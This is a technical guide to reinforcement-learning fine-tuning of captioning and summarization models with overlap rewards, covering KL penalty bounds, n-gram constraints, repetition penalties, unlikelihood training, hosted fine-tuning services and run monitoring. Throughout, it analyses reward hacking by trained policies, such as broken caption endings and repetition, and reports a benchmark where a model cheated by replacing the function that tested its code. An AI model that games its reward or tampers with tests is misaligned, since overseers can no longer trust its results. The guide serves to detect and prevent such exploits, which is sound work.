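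Their other limit does apply here. If a quantity is normally distributed over the starting model's outputs with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within KL divergence $K$ of that model can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With a ROUGE-L standard deviation of 3 points, the 3.6-point gain that Paulus and colleagues got from reinforcement learning alone requires at least 0.7 nats. Real training will use more, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

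### Scores between 0 and 1

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has no upper limit and extreme scores are not rare enough. Suppose the starting model's output scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could draw 1% of its outputs from those scoring above 10,000, keeping their relative probabilities, and otherwise copy the starting model. The average reward would rise by about 200, with a KL distance of only 0.13 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000 and a share of 0.1%, the reward would rise by about 2,000 and the distance would fall to 0.02 nats. If those extreme scores are errors, the policy's average reward is very high but its typical output is no better than before.

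This can't happen with BLEU, ROUGE or GLEU, which lie between 0 and 1, or with CIDEr-D, which cannot exceed 10. The proof that Aouad and colleagues give for their limit starts from an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

For a score between 0 and 1, setting $f$ to $s$ times the score's distance from its average under $\pi_0$, for any $s>0$, and using a standard bound on the last term gives

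$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{s}+\frac{s}{8}.$$

The best choice of $s$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{K/2}$. A policy that moves 0.02 nats from the starting model can therefore gain at most 0.1, whatever text it produces.

The same bound applies to the share of broken captions, and to true quality if that also runs from 0 to 1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits either. If the starting model gives one caption in a thousand a bad ending, a policy needs to move only 2.5 nats to reach the 46% that Guo and colleagues found, or about a quarter of a nat per word for a ten-word caption. By comparison, Stiennon and colleagues looked at a summarization policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting model. Bounded scores rule out the extreme failure, but a policy can still produce many fragments.

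### Resetting the starting model

The frozen copy used for the penalty can be changed during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that copy is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Using a newer checkpoint lets training continue after the penalty has stopped it.

Resetting the starting model to the current policy between rounds gradually removes the protection if the overlap reward stays the same. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies every output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds give the same result as a single round with $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ multiply the fragment's odds against the paraphrase by 300, just as one round at $\beta=0.1$ does, even though each round looks cautious. Once the new starting model writes fragments, the penalty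 also stops discouraging the policy from writing them.

### Loss of variety

Ramamurthy and colleagues measured how the penalty affects variety in their sentiment experiment, where GPT-2 continued movie reviews and a classifier rewarded positive continuations. A higher KL target means a weaker penalty. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The last column gives the number of word pairs that occur only once in all the generated text.

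| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Without the penalty, the policy wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The penalty prevented most of this, but it also removed about two thirds of the gain in sentiment. The perplexity column is biased in favour of the penalised policy, because GPT-2 was both the starting model and the model used to measure perplexity, and a policy that stays close to GPT-2 will naturally have low perplexity under it. The count of word pairs doesn't have this bias.

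An overlap reward with a single reference text probably reduces variety even more, because it favors one wording. Suppose the starting model writes "a man riding a horse" 40% of the time, the paraphrase about the shore 30%, the caption ending in "beach" 20% and the one ending in "street" 10%. Under ROUGE-2 with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes the "beach" caption 81% of the time and the paraphrase 0.2%. The KL distance is only 1 nat, and every caption is still a complete, fluent sentence.

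## Blocking repeated or unseen word sequences

N-gram blocking prevents the model from producing certain word sequences, whereas a KL penalty only discourages broken captions. The blocking can apply when the policy draws its training samples or when the finished model generates text. Repetition penalties and unlikelihood training discourage the same kind of text through the training objective.

### The trigram rule

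Paulus and colleagues did not let their summarizers use any trigram (3-gram) twice in one summary. They applied this rule only at test time, during beam search. At each step, the decoder checked whether the last two words of a partial summary had occurred together earlier in it, and gave zero probability to any word that had followed them there.

Suppose a policy is about to write "a man is riding a horse on a beach on a beach on a beach". The rule against repeated trigrams first applies after "a man is riding a horse on a beach on a". The decoder can't write "beach" next because "on a beach" has already appeared. If the end marker is the next most probable choice, the caption stops there, leaving a fragment instead of a run-on. The policy can also switch to a near-duplicate such as "on a beach on the beach", which contains no repeated trigram.

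Blocking repeated trigrams also allows short repetitions. "Foto aérea aérea aérea da cidade" is allowed because a word has to occur four times in a row before a trigram repeats. The broken Jenson Button summary ended with "In. . . And. .", which contains three full stops in a row, the most that the rule allows. The rule does not affect the fragment "a man riding a horse on a" because it repeats no trigram.

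Paulus and colleagues adopted the rule because the reference summaries in both of their datasets almost never used a trigram twice. The rule also blocks legitimate repetition, so anyone who copies it should check that trigrams rarely repeat in their own reference texts. A summary could mention the "New York Times" only once, and code and lists of similar items often repeat short sequences. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that 0.6% of the 4-grams in human-written Wikipedia passages were repeats, or about one repeat for every two 100-word passages.

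Some decoders interrupt loops without banning any words. In *Pangu Embedded* (2025), a reasoning model's decoder checks recent text for repeated n-grams and, when it finds a loop, inserts a prompt to steer the model out of it. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), leading chat models largely no longer needed a repetition penalty, but open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 still looped unless users sampled with enough randomness.

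Blocking sequences during decoding changes neither the reward nor the policy, so it fails both the scoring test and the removal test. Counting how often the rule applies shows how much the policy would repeat itself without it.

### Allowing only known n-grams during training

Guo and colleagues applied a stricter constraint while the policy was sampling captions during training. They listed the 4-grams that occurred at least five times in the MSCOCO training captions, and the policy could choose only words that completed a 4-gram on this list. This cut the average number of choices per step from more than 9,000 to 56. If the n-grams include the end marker, the constraint also prevents sampled captions from ending in "on a", because human captions rarely end that way.

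(The printed formula multiplies each word's probability by 0 or 1 and then applies a softmax, which would leave every word possible. Working code should set the forbidden words' scores to minus infinity before the softmax.)

The constraint was tested with CIDEr as the reward, on a plain captioning model and on one with attention, which lets the model focus on different parts of the image for each word.

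| Training | Plain: CIDEr | Plain: broken endings | Attention: CIDEr | Attention: broken endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.8 | 0% | 95.1 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 101.8 | 46.4% | 105.7 | 43.7% |
| The same captions, fragments cut off | 96.1 | 0% | 100.8 | 0% |
| Known 3-grams only | 95.1 | 0% | 100.4 | 0% |
| Known 4-grams only | 96.7 | 0% | 102.0 | 0% |
| Words a language model finds likely | 99.4 | 0% | 105.9 | 0% |

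Without the constraint, reinforcement learning raised the attention model's CIDEr by 10.6 points, but 4.9 of those came from broken endings such as "with a". The 4-gram constraint kept 6.9 points of the gain and left no broken endings. Cutting the fragments off the finished captions scored only 1.2 points lower than the 4-gram constraint for the attention model and 0.6 lower for the plain one. The 3-gram constraint scored slightly below the trimmed captions for both models.

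Ten volunteers compared the attention model's captions with and without the 4-gram constraint on 200 images. They preferred the constrained captions 400 times and the unconstrained ones 251 times, and judged them equal 349 times. More than four in ten of the unconstrained captions probably ended in a fragment, so one might expect a larger lead. The volunteers did not rate trimmed captions, so the vote doesn't show that the constraint is better than trimming.

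Guo and colleagues also trained the constrained models differently, sampling ten captions per image and using only the one with the highest reward. Training took about half as long as for the unconstrained model, but part of the speed-up came from this selection.

The constrained model still wrote new captions, since known 4-grams can combine in new ways. About 78% of its captions did not occur in the training data, compared with 59% for the unconstrained model.

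The method in the table's last row uses a small language model, trained on the same captions, to filter words. A word is allowed only if the model gives it at least a minimum probability, which starts at 0.00005 and doubles with every word. Guo and colleagues attribute the better scores to the model's longer context. The advantage over the 4-gram list disappeared on MSCOCO's public test server, where the language-model version scored 104.3 and the 4-gram version 104.7. The unconstrained model scored 109.3 there, with 72.7% of its captions broken.

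The set of allowed words can also come from the policy itself. Ramamurthy and colleagues proposed NLPO, a variant of PPO that samples only from the words a recent copy of the policy finds most probable. Training refreshes the copy at regular intervals, so a fragment that becomes probable in the policy will eventually be allowed too.

Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed outside language model to limit which words the policy could choose. The policy had no supervised training and learned to ask questions about simple images that would lead to a given answer. It succeeded 48% of the time with this constraint and 17% without it. A KL penalty toward the same language model also gave 17%. However, the constrained policy wrote nearly the same question every time. Ten of its questions about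 one image had an average BLEU of 0.95 against each other, compared with 0.44 for a supervised model.

### Forbidding the fragment or no longer paying for it

Rennie and colleagues got rid of the same broken endings by counting the end marker as a word in the reward, which lowers the CIDEr score of a fragment like "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a". Under Guo and colleagues' constraint, that fragment still has a CIDEr score of 146.5, but the policy can't sample it.

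A constraint also doesn't change how the permitted captions rank, so blocking a string moves the policy to the best-scoring string that is left. That string may be wrong in a way that is harder to notice, like the false caption about a street.

The removal test is harder to apply because Guo and colleagues describe the constraint only for training samples and don't say whether it stayed on during testing. If it was off, the zero rate of broken endings means the policy had learned to finish its captions. The end marker should be tested with a longer training run, but no one has reported fragment rates for one. A team can use both remedies, with the marker correcting the reward and the constraint keeping remaining fragments out of the samples.

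### Why constrained samples bias the update

A constraint on the samples means that the text no longer comes from the policy being updated. Let $\pi$ be the policy's distribution over the next word and $S$ the set of allowed words. The sampler draws from

$$\mu(w)=\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(S)}\ \text{ for } w\in S,\qquad \mu(w)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In ordinary policy-gradient training, adding a constant $c$ to every advantage changes nothing on average. With a constrained sampler, it adds

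$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(w)\big]=-c\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

A positive $c$ moves the policy toward the constrained sampler, so the policy learns the constraint. A negative $c$ moves the policy away from that sampler, which raises the probability of the forbidden words even though they never occur in the samples.

Suppose the policy has written "a man riding a horse on a" and would stop there 60% of the time, write "beach" 12% of the time and write some other noun 28% of the time. If the constraint forbids stopping, 30% of the samples contain "beach", and the average ROUGE-2 reward is 0.707. In self-critical training, the baseline could be the policy's own greedy output without the constraint. That output is the fragment, which has a reward of 0.714. The average advantage is then −0.0076, so training makes the policy slightly more likely to stop there, which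 the constraint was supposed to prevent.

GRPO would use the average of the constrained samples as its baseline. The average advantage would then be zero, so the end marker's raw score would not change, and the policy would generate the fragment again once the constraint was removed. Guo and colleagues may have avoided both problems by training only on the best of ten samples, whose advantage is usually positive and so moves the policy toward the constraint.

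The standard correction is to apply the same restriction when computing the policy's probabilities for the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) did this for top-p sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the same formula, but its experiments avoid the issue by sampling from the full vocabulary.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, tested the correction by training a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems, sampling with truncation. After ten steps, the corrected version was 8.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncorrected one on problems outside the training set. A more familiar correction, weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, left 98% of the bias in a 2-billion-parameter model.

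That ratio equals $\pi(S)$, the share of probability that the restriction keeps, so it only shrinks the bias by that factor. Top-p sampling usually keeps nearly all the probability, but an n-gram constraint can discard most of it, as in the horse example, where it keeps only 40%. The uncorrected bias may therefore be much larger than in these experiments, none of which used n-gram constraints.

Under the full correction, the update ignores forbidden words and no longer changes their scores directly. The policy may never learn to avoid them, so the constraint has to stay on when the model is in use.

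### Repetition penalties in the reward

A penalty in the reward avoids this problem, because the policy samples freely and loses reward when it repeats itself. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), which trained a model to detect manipulated images and text, used the share of 3-grams that are repeats:

$$R_{\text{rep}}=-\left(1-\frac{\text{number of distinct 3-grams}}{\text{total number of 3-grams}}\right)$$

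The run-on "a man is riding a horse on a beach on a beach on a beach" has 13 3-grams, 9 of them distinct, so the penalty is 0.31. Its ROUGE-2 reward falls from 0.73 to 0.42, below the 0.50 of "a man riding a horse". With plain recall as the reward, the run-on falls from 1.0 to 0.69, while the same caption without the repeats stays at 1.0. The penalty passes the scoring test on these pairs, so it corrects the reward for run-ons. It does not penalize the fragment or the tripled "aérea", since neither repeats a 3-gram.

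Clipped counts already deny credit for extra copies of a matching word, but this penalty makes the copies cost something.

The formula also penalizes legitimate repetition. *HAPO* (2025) added a 3-gram penalty to a reward for short, correct solutions to math problems. Answers got shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9% on three benchmarks. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and that longer n-grams and a smaller weight might work better. *RLNVR* (2025) penalizes repeated phrases only above 30%, and by at most 0.2. With an overlap reward, another option is to penalize only 3-grams that the output repeats more often than the reference text does.

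Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a reward that penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, much as a brevity penalty does. With enough training, the model padded its answers to hard questions with repetition. An n-gram penalty made the answers shorter and more accurate, and it worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole output. Standard GRPO can't target those tokens because it gives every token in an output the same advantage.

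Near-duplicates are harder to catch by counting. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the reward compared a model's critiques with human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. Switching to F1 helped for a while, but late in training the model wrote identical critiques repeatedly. The remedy was to have the language model that compared the critiques check first for repeated arguments, which can also catch repetition in different words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a judge flags circular reasoning.

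Practical advice often combines several remedies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes repetition to bonuses for surface features such as length, together with a weak KL penalty. It recommends penalties for repetition and excessive length, and a KL coefficient of at least 0.005. When GRPO rescales an overlap reward, that coefficient would be too small to prevent even the fragments with the lowest KL penalty.

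Changing the main reward can also reduce repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a story-writing model against a list of criteria raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6, but a setup that introduced criteria gradually and compared stories in pairs lowered it to 7.5.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues lowered the probability of repeated words directly. Their unlikelihood loss takes a set $C_t$ of unwanted words at each position and penalizes the probability that the model gives them:

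$$L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

In the simpler version, the unwanted words are all the earlier words in the text except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a 100-word continuation, and every word in it that belongs to a repeated n-gram becomes unwanted at its own position. Half of the updates use this sequence-level loss, and half use the model's original training loss.

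They tried this on a language model trained on Wikipedia without an overlap reward. When the model always chose the most probable word, 44.2% of the 4-grams in its continuations were repeats. The simple version lowered this to 28.3%, and 1,500 further updates with the sequence-level version lowered it to 5.8%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising from 25.6 to 26.7.

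Human raters also compared the retrained model with the original model when the original was blocked from repeating 4-grams. Crowd workers preferred the retrained model 60% of the time and language researchers preferred it 74% of the time, but only the researchers' preference was statistically significant. So changing the model's probabilities probably works better than blocking, at least for this kind of text.

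Unlikelihood training should also break loops better than a reward penalty does. Inside a loop, the model gives the next word a probability close to 1. A negative advantage lowers the score of a sampled word with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$, while the unlikelihood loss lowers it in proportion to $p$. At $p=0.99$, and with equal weights, the unlikelihood loss lowers the score 99 times as much.

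*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning. Adding the unlikelihood loss to an overlap reward would restrain the policy without changing any output's score. The usual form of the loss wouldn't stop fragments, but $C_t$, the set of unwanted tokens, can contain any token, so a team could include the end marker after words such as "a" and "with".

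### Penalizing or discarding flagged outputs

Once a program can flag bad outputs, training can either penalize them or leave them out of the update. A 2025 benchmark compared the two methods on programming problems, where a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Without either method, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution reduced cheating to about 0%, and discarding the flagged outputs reduced it to 0.9%.

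The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded outputs and in only one of those that penalized them. Discarding a bad output doesn't train the policy to avoid it, and related behavior can keep growing. If the detector flags most of a batch, the few cheating outputs it misses dominate the update. But discarding did less damage than a penalty when the detector flagged innocent outputs, because a penalty trains the policy against them. Models trained with discarding solved 2.3% more problems.

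These figures come from coding tasks and may not hold for captions or summaries, but the way GRPO calculates advantages supports the same conclusion. The table shows the advantages for a group of four horse captions, with ROUGE-2 as the reward, if a detector flags the fragment.

| Output | No remedy | Fragment discarded | Fragment penalized by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
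| a man riding a horse on a | 0.69 | – | −1.42 |
| a man riding a horse | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | −1.56 | −1.26 | −0.36 |

Discarding the fragment stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. The penalty corrects the reward for any output the detector catches, and it gives the fragment a reward of −0.29. This also lowers the group's average, so training now reinforces the short caption, and it suppresses the paraphrase much less.

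The penalty has to be large enough that the fragment earns less than the short caption. With a penalty of 0.1, the fragment would still earn 0.61, which is more. Captions that end in "a" are easy to detect, so a large penalty is fairly safe there. A detector for repeated n-grams will also flag names and lists, which is a reason to use a smaller penalty or to discard the flagged captions instead.

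Wang and colleagues compared discarding run-ons that reach the length limit with counting them as failures. When the sampler dropped unlikely words and the update did not correct for it, discarding the run-ons made the policy's choices less varied, while counting them as failures made its choices more varied. The difference disappeared when samples came from the full vocabulary.

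## Choosing, combining and monitoring remedies in a hosted service

In a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training code. The customer uploads prompts and reference texts, supplies a grader (the function that scores each output) and adjusts a few settings. The choice of remedies therefore depends on what the grader can compute and which settings the provider exposes.

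### What a grader can contain

OpenAI's *Graders* describes text-similarity graders that compute BLEU, GLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-5, ROUGE-L or a fuzzy match, which compares spelling. Other graders check for an exact string, use a language model to assign a score, or run the customer's Python code. A multigrader combines several of these using a formula that can include arithmetic and functions such as `min` and `max`.

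Some remedies don't need code. Grader inputs are templates, so a customer can append the same made-up word, such as "endmark", to both the output and the reference text so that ROUGE-2 counts sentence endings. The marker has to be a word because the ROUGE library ignores punctuation. If each prompt has two reference texts, the formula can take the `max` of two text-similarity graders.

The template also adds the marker to outputs that the length limit cut off. Python code can avoid this, because it receives each output in the format of OpenAI's chat interface, which records why generation stopped.

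OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether its ROUGE graders return recall, precision or F1, but a customer can find out with one test call. If the reference text has 13 words and begins with "the council", submitting only those two words returns 0.15 if the grader uses recall, 1 if it uses precision and 0.27 if it uses F1.

The Python code runs without network access, with 2 GB of memory and no neural-network library, so it can compute any overlap score but can't run a learned metric such as COMETKiwi. The second score in a blend therefore has to come from a language model that OpenAI hosts.

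### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI gives these dates:

- Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning cannot create training jobs.
- Since July 2, 2026, neither can organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

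Fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

OpenAI has probably already ended reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Microsoft still uses a grader format nearly identical to OpenAI's.

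### What other services allow

As of June 2026, Microsoft Foundry offered reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, and on GPT-5 by invitation. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same overlap scores and Python packages as OpenAI. It also describes an endpoint grader, still in private preview, that sends outputs to a server the customer chooses, which could run COMETKiwi.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announces reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen. Customers write the grader as a function on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code, or use a language model as the judge. Google's service tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* sends outputs to a scoring program hosted by the customer, which can include any learned metric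 the customer can run.

None of these four providers lists a KL coefficient among its reinforcement settings. OpenAI's *Methods* lists a coefficient for the distance from the starting model only under DPO, which learns from preference pairs. AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* and Google's *Class ReinforcementTuningHyperParameters* cover batch size, learning rate, output length and the number of samples per prompt, but not a KL penalty. The providers may still apply a fixed KL penalty internally, but customers cannot adjust it.

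Fireworks AI exposes more of the trainer. The customer's code scores each output from 0 to 1, and the documented job settings include a KL coefficient and the usual sampling controls. The default top-k is 40 in a November 2025 copy of the parameter guide, so the policy samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Like other sampling restrictions, this can bias the update unless the trainer corrects for it. Setting top-k to 0 and leaving top-p at 1 turns the restriction off. Customers can also raise or lower the probability of individual tokens, but the same adjustment applies everywhere in the text, so it can't forbid "a" only at the end of a caption.

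SeekrFlow, a smaller service that trains with GRPO, has BLEU and ROUGE graders and a language-model judge. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* lists no grader for custom code, so blending is the only remedy from the grader group that customers can use.

With Thinking Machines' Tinker, launched in October 2025, customers instead write the training loop themselves and call functions that compute gradients, update the weights and generate samples, so they can add a likelihood term or a constrained sampler by writing the code for it.

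In this table, "no" means that the documentation lists no way to do it.

| Remedy | OpenAI, Microsoft, Bedrock, Google | Fireworks | SeekrFlow | Own training loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End marker counted as a word | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Length term | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Several reference texts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Blend with a second score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repetition penalty | yes | yes | no | yes |
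| Maximum-likelihood term | no | no | no | yes |
| KL coefficient | no | yes | no | yes |
| N-gram constraint on samples | no | no | no | yes |

Customers can approximate the maximum-likelihood term by running supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* supports that sequence, and Fireworks has a setting for starting from an earlier model. The policy then begins reinforcement learning with good sentence endings, but no supervised loss preserves them during that training.

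Amazon's other service, SageMaker, offers a KL penalty but has no preset reward function for n-gram overlap. AWS's *RFT* lists a KL coefficient of up to 0.1 for the serverless version, where the only preset reward functions check mathematics and code. If the trainer rescales rewards as GRPO does, even the maximum coefficient would have the same effect as one of only about 0.003 with a typical ROUGE reward that isn't rescaled.

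### A summarization grader, before and after

Providers mostly recommend reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with clearer answers than summarization. OpenAI advises using it where experts working independently would agree on the answer, and Microsoft (2026) prefers prompting or supervised fine-tuning for style and tone. This guidance is another reason to try a supervised run first.

Suppose a customer wants one-sentence news summaries and starts with a grader that uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L. For one article, the reference text is "The council voted to close two libraries in March after a budget shortfall." Before training, the customer scores three test outputs. The texts and the judge's scores are invented for illustration.

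| Output | ROUGE-L (old reward) | Judge | Finished | Distinct 3-grams | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two libraries will close in March because the council is short of money. | 0.31 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| The council voted to close two libraries in March after a | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| The council voted to close two libraries in March, two libraries in March, two libraries in March. | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

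ROUGE-L alone ranks the only good summary last. Under ROUGE-L, an end marker wouldn't fix this. The revised grader is a multigrader with this formula:

```
0.2 * rouge + 0.4 * judge + 0.2 * finished + 0.2 * distinct
```

The judge is a language model that reads the article and rates the summary from 0 to 1. `finished` is a short Python check that returns 1 if the output stopped by itself and ends in a full stop that doesn't follow a word like "a" or "with". `distinct` is the share of the output's 3-grams that are distinct, so the repetitive summary gets 9 out of 15. Outputs under three words have no 3-grams, so the code needs a special case for them. Writing these terms as bonuses instead of penalties keeps the total between 0 and 1 and doesn't affect training that compares outputs for the same prompt.

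The weights follow from the ROUGE-L gaps. The fragment's ROUGE-L is 0.61 higher than the good summary's, which adds 0.12 in the formula, but the fragment loses 0.2 for being unfinished. The repetitive summary's higher ROUGE-L adds 0.06, but it loses 0.08 for its repeats. The good summary would therefore rank first even if the judge gave all three the same score.

The customer should then look for the next exploit. The broken sentence "The council voted to close two libraries in March after a budget." passes the ending check because it ends in a noun and a full stop, and its ROUGE-L is 0.96. If the judge gives it 0.5, its total is 0.79, just below the good summary's. If the judge gives it 0.6, its total is 0.83, which is higher than the good summary's.

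One fix is to cap the overlap score by replacing `rouge` with `min(rouge, 0.4)`. The broken sentence then gets 0.72 even with a judge score of 0.6, and the good summary stays at 0.82. A reasonable cap is the ROUGE-L that one person's summary typically gets when scored against another person's.

The cap also limits ROUGE-L's influence late in training, which a small weight can't do. By that stage, all the outputs for a prompt may be finished, free of repeats and scored equally by the judge. ROUGE-L is then the only score that differs, and GRPO's rescaling gives it full influence whether its weight is 0.2 or 0.02. With the cap, outputs with ROUGE-L above 0.4 tie, so training stops favoring the one closest to the reference text. The cap therefore suits summaries better than tasks where the exact wording matters.

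The choice of judge also affects the ranking. Microsoft recommends starting with its cheapest GPT-4.1 grader and moving to stronger ones as the scoring instructions become stable. Each switch changes the reward, so the customer should score the test outputs again before the next run.

### What to watch during a run

The average reward that providers chart can rise whether the text gets better or worse. Microsoft's documentation lists a large divergence between reward metrics as a possible sign of reward hacking. A gap between training and validation reward reveals overfitting, but a policy that has learned to end its output before the noun earns a higher reward on validation prompts too, so the two curves rise together. A better sign, given in Microsoft's April 2026 guide, is that evaluation scores improve while the outputs get visibly worse.

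Charts of output length can also mislead, because reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In a sample training record that OpenAI published, responses averaged 3,376 tokens, of which 3,330 were reasoning, leaving 46 for the answer. If the answers doubled in length, the total would rise by only 1.4%, which would be hard to see on a chart. The measurements below should therefore use the answer alone.

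OpenAI reports the average score of each grader in a multigrader separately, so a customer can monitor a run by adding a grader for each measure and multiplying its score by zero in the formula. The measure's average then appears in the results without affecting training. A customer who hosts the scoring program, as with Google, can log the measures there.

| Measure | Stop when | Change first |
|---|---|---|
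| A quality score kept out of the reward | it falls at two evaluations in a row while the reward rises | cap or reduce the part of the reward that is rising fastest |
| Answer length | the average drifts away from that of the reference texts, or more answers reach the token limit | raise the limit if the reference texts come close to it; otherwise add a length term |
| Share of unfinished endings | it rises clearly above the starting model's | raise the limit for answers that were cut off; strengthen the ending check for answers that stopped early |
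| Share of repeated 3-grams | it exceeds that of the reference texts and keeps rising | give more weight to distinct 3-grams |
| Blind reading of top-scoring answers | readers prefer the starting model's answers | add the fault they describe to the test outputs, then revise the grader until it ranks them correctly |

Microsoft's guide gives no numerical thresholds, and the right ones depend on the sample size. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are unfinished. In a validation set of 200 answers, about two would be unfinished on average, and seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than 0.5% of checks. Seven unfinished answers are a good reason to stop, but three or four are only a reason to look at them.

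The quality score should come from a different family than the judge in the reward, because related metrics tend to share errors. If the judge is a GPT model, another company's model is a better choice than a larger GPT. ROUGE-2 would likewise be a poor check on ROUGE-L.

Response length is worth monitoring even when the reward looks good. Fireworks' parameter guide notes that longer responses improve the reward on summarization and story tasks, and suggests a limit of up to 16,384 tokens. But a longer summary may score higher only because the reward favors length. The customer can test this by padding a few good summaries with true but unimportant details and scoring them again.

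Bedrock also reports entropy (AWS News Feed, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, 2026). A sharp drop suggests that the policy is settling on a few phrasings. Some decline is normal as a policy learns, so a sharp drop is a reason to read the answers before deciding to stop training.

For the blind reading, the customer can sample several answers to each of 30 prompts from both the current policy and the starting model. For each prompt, readers compare the highest-scoring answer from each model, because training reinforces high-scoring answers most. They see each pair in random order, without scores. If the two models were equally good, the starting model would win 20 or more of the 30 comparisons only about 5% of the time. A few low-scoring answers are worth reading separately, since they may be good paraphrases that the grader marks down.

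### Which version to keep

When one of these measures signals a problem, the customer should return to the last version saved before that measure changed. That version may not have been kept. OpenAI's service saves the model at every validation step but keeps only the three versions with the highest validation reward. If the grader has a flaw, those may be the three that exploit it most. Pausing a job also saves the current model, so a customer can pause early to keep a version that would not have ranked in the top three.

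Google deploys the last saved version of the model after a successful run, although customers can set how often the service saves one. Bedrock uses early stopping by default, according to AWS News Feed's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). If it stops only when the reward levels off, it will not stop a run in which the reward keeps rising while the text gets worse. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, and the pause is a convenient time for a blind reading. If the customer resumes the job, no further spending limit applies.

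Customers who can't set a KL coefficient can restrain the model mainly by picking an earlier version of it. This worked as well as the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' tests, which used learned rewards.

The customer should change only one thing in the next run, as Microsoft advises, or they won't know which change helped. The run should also start from the original model, because a policy that nearly always stops at "after a" will rarely sample a finished sentence, so even a corrected grader will have few good endings to reinforce.
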